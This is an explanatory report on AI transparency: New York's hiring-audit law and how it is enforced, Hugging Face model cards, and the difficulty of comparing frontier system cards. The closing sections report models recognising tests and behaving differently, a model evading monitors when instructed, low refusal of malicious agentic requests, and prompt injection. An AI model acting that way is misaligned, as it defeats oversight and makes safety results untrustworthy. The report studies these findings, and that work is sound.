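Suppose two employers use the same software. One gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and the CV 30%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't. Applicants would see the same screens at both and couldn't tell which employer the law covered.

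Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when someone outside the company finds no report and can't tell whether its absence breaks the law. They give seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the law. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be waiting for an auditor. It may have an audit and be keeping it private. Or the searcher may have missed something because the employer sends its notices by email or post, or put its documents somewhere hard to find.

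Of the 26 employers that answered the emails from Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. But the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge an employer's decision, and researchers can't work out what share of covered employers comply without knowing how many are covered.

Wright and colleagues would cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. One benefit of the present rule is that it gives employers a reason to rely less on software, and this definition would remove that reason. But an applicant who knew that a company used such a tool could then conclude that a report ought to exist.

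### Unpublished, unfindable and unusable reports

An applicant can go uninformed under Local Law 144 for three different reasons, and fixing one leaves the other two in place. Discussions of the law often treat its poor results as a single failure of transparency.

| What went wrong | Evidence from New York | What could fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employer published no report | Several auditors said clients had paid for audits and declined to post them | A scope that employers can't decide for themselves, and penalties for withholding |
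| The employer published a report, but the applicant couldn't find it | Two employers sent Consumer Reports audits that the search had missed | A city register and a standard web address |
| The applicant found a report but couldn't use it | None of the 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study explained enough to guide a decision about applying | A plain explanation, and a choice for the applicant to make |

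Employers have a reason not to publish their audit results, because a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case against them. The city's maximum penalty for one violation lasting a year is $547,500, and Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may consider that a smaller risk than a discrimination case.

The published results appear to be selective. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell short of the four-fifths rule. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about the report, and may have removed it because it had stopped using the tool.

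Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of their audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This may be consistent with the Cornell result, because the Cornell reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and the low ones were scattered at random, about half of all reports of that length would contain at least one. How good published audits look therefore depends heavily on whether someone counts low ratios or audits that contain one.

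Finding a report is probably the easiest problem to solve. The city keeps no public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws of this kind require employers to file each audit with the regulator, which would publish it, and to post it themselves at a predictable web address containing the law's name and the year. A public register would also help separate the first two problems in the table, because someone who found no entry would know that the employer hadn't filed an audit, though not whether it was required to.

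The reports in the Cornell study were mostly tables of rates and ratios with little explanation, and the law doesn't even require auditors to explain that a lower ratio is worse. Some of the explanations are misleading. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor who wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". They also describe an auditor that marked tools as "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

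Applicants also have nothing to compare the ratio with. Suppose the women's ratio is 0.75 with the software and 0.65 when the same company's recruiters read applications themselves. A woman who saw only the first figure and asked for human review would have worsened her chances. No law requires employers to publish the second figure.

### The state's audit of the city

An applicant who suspects a violation can complain to the DCWP. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that period, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The state's auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line, and only three reached the right place. DLA Piper also reports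 that 75% of the calls were misdirected.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the state's review. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits of hiring tools and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. Staff on the city's 311 line sent many test callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer. The city's website had no clear instructions for complaining about a hiring tool.

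In testimony to the City Council on another bill, the DCWP had said that it had not received a significant number of complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". It told the state's auditors in its response that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. A low number of complaints is weak evidence that non-compliance is rare. To complain, an applicant has to know that software scored her, suspect that the law covers it and then reach the right department. Twelve calls are a small sample, but if members of the public fared as badly, the department would have received only two complaints from eight attempts to complain by phone.

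The department had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

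All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The 17 potential violations were therefore by companies that had at least tried to comply. A check like this can't find employers that have published nothing, which are the ones applicants most need the city to find.

### The city's response, and enforcement in 2026

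Timko and Schmidt report that the DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, more help from the technology office, and monitoring of whether employers renew their audits each year. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state's auditors had found.

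These refusals do little to change null compliance. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). In November, the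 law firm advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. These developments suggest that employers should expect more scrutiny, but none of them is a penalty under Local Law 144.

The law may already have done some good inside companies. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, but that doesn't help people applying to the companies that still use them.

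### Where to put a notice, when to send it, and what the applicant can do

An employer that wants applicants to see a notice should put it in the job advertisement or application form, where they already have to go, just as a restaurant's hygiene grade is posted in its window. Trained students often failed to find a notice after half an hour of looking, but one just above the form's "submit" button would reach almost everyone who applies. The full audit can go in a public register, where researchers, journalists and lawyers can compare employers and pass on what they learn.

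The right moment depends on what the applicant is still able to decide.

| Moment | What the applicant can do | What she needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the advertisement | Apply here or spend the time on another job | That software will score applicants, and what it assesses |
| Before the software scores her | Ask for human review or a disability accommodation | How to ask, by when, and whether the employer has to agree |
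| After a rejection | Complain, or get legal advice | Whether software scored her, and where to send a complaint |

A single notice in the advertisement won't cover all three. Someone who applied to 40 companies in March is unlikely to remember in May which of them used scoring software, so the rejection email should repeat that the company used it and link to the city's complaint page.

The impact ratio is missing from the last column because it would rarely change these decisions. A woman choosing between two similar employers might prefer the one with a ratio of 0.95 to the one with 0.75, if both figures came from the employers' own hiring. But when the data are pooled across employers and there is no figure for human recruiters, she has little reason to act on the difference. A regulator has reason to act on it because it can demand the underlying records.

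Notices can also discourage people from applying. Wright and colleagues cite a field experiment in which equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements reduced applications from members of minority groups. A warning about biased software could have the same effect on the people the law is meant to protect, particularly if their only alternative is to abandon the application. An employer could test for this by showing the notice to a random half of the people who open the form and comparing how many in each half complete it.

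A usable notice for a job with a recorded interview might read: "Software will score your recorded answers for customer-service skills. We interview the 50 people with the highest scores. If you would like a recruiter to assess your recording instead, tick this box before you submit. We accept every request, and recruiters don't see who ticked it." Only an employer that has set up such a process can honestly write the last two sentences. An employer that grants requests only when the law requires it should say so, or applicants will waste time on requests it will refuse.

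## Writing model cards that developers use when they choose a model

A downstream developer who dislikes what a disclosure reveals can usually choose another model, whereas New York's job applicants usually have no alternative. Hugging Face hosted more than 2.6 million public models in February 2026. But many model cards leave out the facts that would lead a developer to reject a model, and researchers have put more effort into counting what cards contain than observing how people use them.

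### How developers choose a model

A small company might want software to sort customers' emails into positive, negative and neutral. *HugSelect* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing a model, lists what the company may have to compare: model families, fine-tuned variants (trained further for a narrower task), quantized versions (compressed to run on cheaper hardware), licences, hardware requirements and quality. The company has to collect this information from several places. Hugging Face's data fields may give the licence and size, the model card may describe intended uses and limitations, and users' comments may be the only source on speed or odd behaviour.

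Many people choose a model by asking someone they trust. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they pick language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, social media or individual experts, and one estimated that 90% of choices are made this way. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score or users' votes. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs. The interviewees were six students and two postdoctoral researchers, recruited through one university department and personal contacts, so the study is weak evidence about companies. But they should find technical documents easier to read than most buyers would, and most of them still went to other people first.

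A developer may not know whether a model's licence allows commercial use, or how well the model handles emails in Portuguese. A model card can provide this information, and it may be most useful for ruling models out. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) quotes an analyst who imagined having "six or seven model cards open" and using them to eliminate candidates. But documented cases of a team rejecting a model because of its card are hard to find.

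### What the cards contain

Hugging Face displays a model's README file as its card and does not check the content before publication, according to *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023). *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the usual baseline for what developers write in these cards, found that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models, or 43%, had cards on October 1, 2022. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The share with cards has not changed much since then. *PTMPicker* (2025) reports non-empty cards for 47% of about 544,000 models.

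Liang and colleagues automatically searched each card for keywords that indicate particular sections. About 74% of cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. The last two were more common among the 100 most-downloaded models, where 39% of cards had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. But 89% of the limitations sections in that group included a disclaimer, typically one like "not intended for production", which protects the author but doesn't tell a reader what goes wrong.

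For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and checked 39 items for each model. They found nothing about bias, risks or limitations for 96% of the models, and nothing about out-of-scope uses for 99%. For 23%, they couldn't establish what the answers meant, because the models returned codes such as "LABEL_0" and nobody had explained which category each code stood for.

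The top 100 models in the sample account for more than 99.99% of downloads of models of this kind, so the other four-fifths of the sample has almost no users. The cards that most developers see are probably better than the 96% figure suggests.

Other researchers have produced very different numbers by choosing other samples and definitions. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 models that were ready for use, ignoring text such as "More information needed", which some software inserts under each heading of a new card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 cards from models of many types and sizes. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched for words related to safety in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, meaning general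 models that anyone can download and run.

| Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 456,545 usable models, with or without cards | Risks or limitations, excluding placeholder text | 2% |
| 500 sentiment models | Any information on bias, risks or limitations | 4% |
| 32,111 cards | A limitations section | 17% |
| 100 varied cards | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Safety-related content | 75% |

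The highest figure also comes from the most lenient count. Chae and colleagues' list of search words includes "capabilities" under both "information security" and "chemical, biological and nuclear dangers", so a card that praised a model's "reasoning capabilities" would match both. The table most likely shows that popular models' cards often mention risk, but few cards of any kind contain a statement that a reader could check.

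Developers who choose a model by its leaderboard score may find especially little information about its risks. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 open-source models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and found that each standard deviation increase in a model's score was associated with about 53% lower odds that its card documented risks. Cards can also lack information that developers need for legal compliance. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from published guidelines and checked ten cards for them, including five that earlier researchers had praised. All ten cards explained the model's data and test results, but none described a way to keep the model accurate after release.

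### Cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a good card affects downloads. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One team member, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took around 40 minutes each to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

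Downloads of the 16 models that received cards in the week of November 14, 2022, rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models that had received cards a week earlier rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why only the later batch outpaced its comparison group. With only 16 models in that batch, a few that happened to become popular that month could have produced much of the increase. The abstract of the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2024 no longer mentioned the experiment.

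A larger and more consistent rise in downloads would still be poor evidence that developers had chosen well. Software downloads models automatically, and a person who tries five models and keeps one adds five downloads. More importantly, an accurate card should lead some people not to download the model. Suppose 1,000 developers look at a model that would suit 80 of them. Without a card, 200 download it, including all 80. With a good card, 110 of the other 120 decide against it. Downloads fall from 200 to 90, although everyone the model suits still downloads it, and a researcher who measured only downloads would conclude that the card had done harm.

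Correlations between cards and popularity have the same weakness, and they also don't show which causes which. Kadasi and colleagues ranked their 500 models by completeness of documentation and by downloads, and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two rankings (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). That could be because developers of popular models have more reason to write full cards, rather than because full cards attract downloads. Completeness correlated much more weakly with performance, at about 0.15 to 0.23 on most of their tests, so a developer who picked the model with the fullest card would do only slightly better than one who ignored the cards.

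The most recent comparison, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), analysed 66,909 models. The cards of the most-downloaded tenth had a median length of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom four-fifths, and contained more code examples and more links to papers and source code. These differences are modest. A random card from the top group would be longer than a random card from the bottom group about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues make no causal claim. They also did not measure whether cards had limitations sections, though they found text on intended use, limitations or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards that they read. Chae and colleagues found no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related words in their 500 cards, so popular models' cards may be longer for reasons that have little to do with safety.

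Code examples are probably worth including in a model card, whether or not they make the model more popular. A developer who can run a model within a minute can try it on her own data, which may teach her more than the rest of the card. *Generate with CodeXHug* (2026) points out that the card for deberta-large-mnli, a very popular Microsoft language model, contains no usage example.

### What confused readers, and what helped

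Hugging Face's *User Studies* reports a 2022 survey of eight model card readers, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. They most often wanted to know the model's task, followed by its training data and how to run it. They ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among those they would read first, and found it one of the hardest to write. Its high rank in the reading order may partly reflect the questionnaire, which listed the sections in a similar order.

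Crisan and colleagues first consulted ten experts, all of whom doubted that non-specialists would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. They then recruited 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no formal training in the field. Half wrote code regularly. Each analyst read the real card of a model that labels sentences as positive or negative, and described their thoughts aloud.

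Almost half of the analysts could not say correctly what the model did. Four thought it classified text in some general way and couldn't predict what its output would be. One mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly weren't confident, and one of them called the answer a guess. The confusion arose partly because readers had to combine two cards, one for a general language model called DistilBERT and another for the version fine-tuned to detect sentiment. Vocabulary caused problems too. One analyst took "bias" to mean overfitting, a technical fault in training, rather than discrimination. Another agreed that unintended uses mattered but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?"

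The analysts then tried an interactive card. It opened with a short bulleted summary and hid technical details until the reader asked for them. It defined terms, showed results for different groups of people, and warned when a group was too small for its result to be reliable. Readers could type in their own sentences and see how the model labelled them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found this version easier to read and understand. But they had all seen the ordinary card first and watched a demonstration of the interactive one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice and explanation.

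Most of Hugging Face's respondents, by contrast, found an interactive card overwhelming. The two groups may have reacted differently because they were comparing it with different ordinary cards. Hugging Face's respondents had seen one they considered concise and readable, whereas many of Crisan and colleagues' analysts had just failed to understand theirs. Either way, an author can adopt the summary, definitions and warnings without building anything interactive.

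One of the analysts expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching, which is enough time for about 150 words. An author should spend those words on facts that let a reader stop early:

- what goes in and what comes out, as in "reads one English sentence and labels it positive or negative"
- the languages and kinds of text on which the author tested the model
- the longest input it accepts
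- the memory or hardware it needs
- whether the licence allows commercial use
- the most serious known weakness, with a number

A code example can come next, followed by the training details. Authors may also write better cards if they are reminded to document a model while they are still developing it. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that gives data scientists these reminders, especially about the model's ethical aspects. In a trial with 16 participants, those who used the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns.

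### Cards for people who modify and republish models

Chae and colleagues argue that current model cards fail the developers who take an open-weight model, change it and release the result. For example, one developer might fine-tune a model on answers generated by another company's chatbot, a second might compress the result, and a third might build a health helpline on it. The third developer needs to know which earlier models influenced this one, who trained it to refuse harmful requests and how, and whether it still refuses when users disguise what they want. Chae and colleagues say that cards rarely disclose this history in any standard form, and that safety sections often rely on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing what anyone tested.

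The law leaves much of this to the author. According to Chae and colleagues, the EU's duty to inform downstream providers generally doesn't cover models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk, and most open-weight models fall below the computing threshold in California's SB 53. Only 21% of the 500 cards referred to an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, and about 61% of the models had licences that permit almost any use.

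Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would record a model's ancestry, its safety training and its observed behaviour under attempted misuse. They also want licences to incorporate use policies, so that one document doesn't permit what another prohibits.

Other research supports their complaint about missing history. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that the card of a modified model often extends the card of the original, and Crisan and colleagues' analysts struggled with such a pair. There is also good reason to doubt that old test results apply in a new setting. The F1 scores (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) that developers reported in Kadasi and colleagues' sample averaged 0.74, but the average was 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments that none of the models had seen. Kadasi and colleagues' claim that about 88% of authors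 overstated their models' performance goes too far. They generally didn't know what data an author had used and tested the models on other datasets, so a lower score may show only that the original result didn't carry over.

The evidence for the proposed remedy is weaker. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure rarely informs anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards are "more sophisticated and technically capable" than ordinary consumers. Some are, but the 20 analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study worked with such models and often couldn't follow a card, and one of the computer scientists in Sadeghi and colleagues' study didn't know what the columns of a leaderboard meant. Individuals, rather than companies or other organisations, had contributed about 88% of the models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined.

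The safety card would also take a lot of work to fill in. It has nine parts and dozens of boxes to tick, and it covers the section that Hugging Face's respondents already found among the hardest to write. Many cards made from existing templates are full of placeholder text, and a longer template could lead to more of them. Chae and colleagues accept that too many items could defeat the purpose, and they leave it to future research to find out whether their scheme would reduce misuse.

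An author with little time could still cover the essential history in three sentences, saying which model she started from, what she changed, and which tests she repeated afterwards. The list of repeated tests matters most to the next developer, who would otherwise have to guess whether a result copied from the original card still holds.

### Rewriting a vague limitation

The newspaper editor who wants to filter abusive comments is now comparing two models. Both cards warn that the model "may produce biased output". She can't use this to choose between them, and it gives her no reason to change how she would run either one. The author of model A could replace it with the following (the figures are invented):

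> This model wrongly flags 18% of acceptable comments that mention a disability, against 6% of other acceptable comments. We measured this in May 2026 on 2,000 English comments from US news sites, half of which mentioned a disability, using the default settings. Three people had judged every comment acceptable. If you delete flagged comments automatically, you will remove nearly one in five acceptable comments about disability. We recommend having a moderator check flagged comments first, or choosing another model if disability is a common subject on your site.

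The new version identifies the people affected and gives their error rate beside everyone else's, because 18% alone could mean that the model is poor at everything. The test conditions let a reader judge how closely her site resembles the one tested. The last two sentences describe what would happen to her commenters at that rate and give her two ways to prevent it.

Suppose model B's author publishes equivalent figures of 10% and 9%, and the two models catch abuse equally well. The editor's site and a disability charity's forum each receive 10,000 acceptable comments a month. Of these, 500 on the editor's site and 8,000 on the charity's forum mention a disability.

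| Acceptable comments wrongly flagged each month | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News site | 660 | 905 |
| Charity forum | 1,560 | 980 |

The charity should choose model B. The editor has a harder decision, because model A makes fewer mistakes overall but does much worse on comments about disability. She might pick A and have a moderator check the flagged comments that mention a disability, which would include about 90 wrongly flagged ones a month as well as any abusive ones. With the original warnings, both buyers would probably have chosen by price or popularity.

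An author doesn't need a large budget for this. With 1,000 comments in each group, the 18% figure is accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points. With 100 in each, the same results would put the gap between the groups anywhere from about 3 to 21 points, which is imprecise but enough to warn people. One person could label 200 comments in an afternoon. An author can't test every use of a general-purpose model this way, but she can start with the two or three that people mention most often in the model's discussion pages.

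The writer of a model card should say specifically what she hasn't tested. A developer with social media data who reads "We tested this model only on English product reviews and don't know how it performs on social media posts" knows to run a test before relying on the model.

A developer who later fine-tunes model A on messages from a gaming forum shouldn't copy the 18% as if it described the new version. They could write: "The original model wrongly flagged 18% of acceptable comments that mentioned a disability. We have since trained it on 20,000 gaming messages and have not repeated that test."

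## Making a long system card readable and comparable

A 600-word model card takes two or three minutes to read. The leading AI companies' system cards take about two hours each, and in September 2026 Anthropic published two of them three weeks apart. Most customers and officials don't have time to read them, so what they know about a card probably comes from a summary by an analyst, a journalist or an AI model.

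### Inside a 210-page card

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The two names refer to one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. The card opens with a four-page executive summary, a five-page table of contents and a short introduction, followed by seven main sections.

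| Section | Pages | What it covers | Who most needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks under the company's safety policy | 31 | Whether the model could help make chemical or biological weapons, undermine human oversight or greatly speed up AI research | Regulators, outside risk researchers |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | How well it breaks into software, and which requests the safeguards block | Regulators, security teams |
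| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | Companies building products for the public |
| Agentic safety | 13 | How the model behaves when it acts on a computer, including when someone tries to hijack it | Companies connecting it to email, browsers or code |
| Alignment | 49 | Whether it misleads users, oversteps its instructions or notices that it is in a test | Safety researchers, regulators |
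| Model welfare | 27 | How the model describes its own circumstances and preferences | Researchers on the moral status of AI |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, law, health and languages | Downstream developers, purchasing offices |

A company that wants the model to handle customers' email needs only 16 of the system card's roughly 210 pages. Its main worry should be prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message and the model follows them. Nine pages cover that, about three cover how the model misleads users, and the executive summary takes up the other four or so. But the table of contents lists sections by subject and test name, so a manager who has never heard of prompt injection won't know to turn to page 81. Anthropic could add a half-page reading guide at the front, like the last column of the table.

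Some answers are in other documents. The cybersecurity results are for Mythos with its safeguards off. When Fable's filters flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it, so Anthropic reports no cybersecurity results for Fable and refers readers to the card for Opus 4.8. The misalignment risk section lists amendments to numbered claims in the company's August risk report and makes little sense without that report. Similarly, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as in two earlier cards, so a newcomer had to open three documents.

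### Two hours a card, and a new card every few weeks

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, measures how much there is to read in 22 model and system cards, which contain about 476,000 words in total. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average.

An adult reading at 240 words a minute, roughly the average for ordinary English prose, would need a little over two hours to read one system card and about 33 hours to read the whole set. Both figures are probably too low, since few people read tables of test results at that speed.

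Someone who read for an hour every working day would need almost seven weeks to finish the set. If she had started on September 10, when Campsie and colleagues published their count, Anthropic would have released Claude Opus 5.5 before she was a third of the way through. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models the week before she started. Half of the 28 models listed on Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that grew out of the same project, came out between July and September 2026.

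### Why the numbers don't line up

Even a reader with 33 hours available would struggle to say which model was safer. Matching passages are hard to find because documents organize the same information differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in the documentation it examined, with usage information under 97 names and evaluation information under 52. Most of those cards came from Hugging Face, but the largest companies' documents don't match either. Anthropic puts prompt injection under "agentic safety", while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts it under "robustness". Companies also run different tests, often because they have invented new tests for risks that the old ones miss.

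Two companies can also use the same test with different settings. HealthBench is a public test of how well models answer health questions, and long answers can score higher because they have more chances to include something the graders want. OpenAI therefore takes points off answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. The Astra card gives both sets of scores. The older GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment but trails it by 56.5 to 58.3 afterward. A reader who compared another company's unadjusted score with OpenAI's adjusted one could easily misjudge which model did better. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had configured the test wrongly, so comparisons from early September may use figures that the card no longer contains.

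Many scores are now close to the maximum. In Anthropic's test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, so a better model could score only slightly higher. Companies respond by retiring tests, which makes it harder for readers to compare new models with earlier ones. Campsie and colleagues argue that differences near the ceiling mean less, which is reasonable for capability scores but can be wrong for safety. On one set of OpenAI's prompt injection tests, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The share that got through therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a reduction by a factor of 18. Companies could make such improvements easier to see by reporting failures instead of successes.

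The hardest problem is that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of the card for Astra's successor, highlights OpenAI's finding that the newer model showed more signs of this than Astra did. If one model notices tests more often than another, its better safety score may reflect that rather than safer behaviour in use. A company can help by reporting, beside the safety score, how often the model mentioned being in a test, but Mowshowitz thinks Astra also recognises tests without mentioning it.

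### Comparing two models released in the same week

OpenAI published the Astra card two days after Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A government official might want to know which company's model would help a hacker more.

She might start with the companies' own ratings. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower of its two tiers. These ratings aren't directly comparable because the companies define their levels differently. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a model to conduct complete operations by itself, develop new offensive methods and adapt to keep its access, so a model could be Critical under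 OpenAI's definition without reaching Tier 2.

She could turn to a test that both companies used. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 "flags" for progress, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. OpenAI's result appeared in the press as well as the card, and The Next Web (2026) reported it as 100% for Astra and 78.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

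The official can't tell from those percentages what OpenAI counted. Anthropic reports three measures, including the average number of flags, which was 11.80 in ordinary runs and 12.61 in runs where the software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. If all 16 flags are available for every flaw, those averages are 74% and 79% of the total.

| If OpenAI's percentages count... | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
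| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that ended in a full exploit | 54% | 78.5% | 100% |
| Flags captured | 74% to 79% | 78.5% | 100% |

Mythos 5.1 is either 24 points behind OpenAI's older model or about level with it. Astra leads in both rows, but the comparison is valid only if the two companies tested under similar conditions. Anthropic switched off all safeguards, used the standard software supplied with the test, and allowed 300 turns per run. Anthropic warns that its results may not be directly comparable with public leaderboards.

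Neither company's figure measures what an ordinary customer can do with the model. Fable passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI limited Astra at launch to defensive work such as reviewing code and blocked it from creating exploits. The official can reasonably conclude that Astra is probably stronger on this test. To find out by how much, she would have to ask both companies how many full exploits each model produces under the same conditions.

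### Who reads the cards, and what they pass on

Zvi Mowshowitz is probably the best-known regular reader of system cards. His reviews are often book-length, according to Campsie and colleagues, so they suit specialists better than someone with ten minutes. In his review of the GPT-6.2 card, he skips material that has to be included "in case something goes wrong" but contains nothing unexpected. His post on *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* focuses on what changed and advises confused readers to ask an AI model. People who rely on his reviews also get his opinions. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, but he wrote that it seemed "pretty misaligned" to him.

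Shorter accounts of a model's safety leave out more of the findings. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of the model working as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. The opening safety paragraph of Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), omits this result. It mentions record scores on the company's automated behavioural audit and better resistance to prompt injection, along with a vaguer statement that the model "still has limits". The summary line of Franzen's (2026) trade-press report, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, also gives the audit result rather than the refusal rate. Both results can be true because they come from different tests, but a company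 whose agent takes requests from strangers needs to know about the low refusal rate.

Journalists can also make a finding sound worse than it is. Android Central's subheading described Astra as "capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors". OpenAI had reported that the model could sometimes evade monitoring, but that this finding came largely from tests in which researchers instructed it to try. Readers who see only the subheading may think OpenAI found the model hiding its reasoning without being told to.

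Some qualifications do reach news coverage. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, and explained in the next sentence that Fable's result excluded nine tasks. That qualification was probably easy to keep because it was short and concerned one number.

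Outside testers can publish their own findings separately. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, put its part of the Opus 5.5 card on its own website, noting that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Anthropic's executive summary describes outside testing as consistent with its conclusion that the model is far from replacing its researchers. METR adds that it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, which helps an official judge how strongly the testing supports Anthropic's conclusion.

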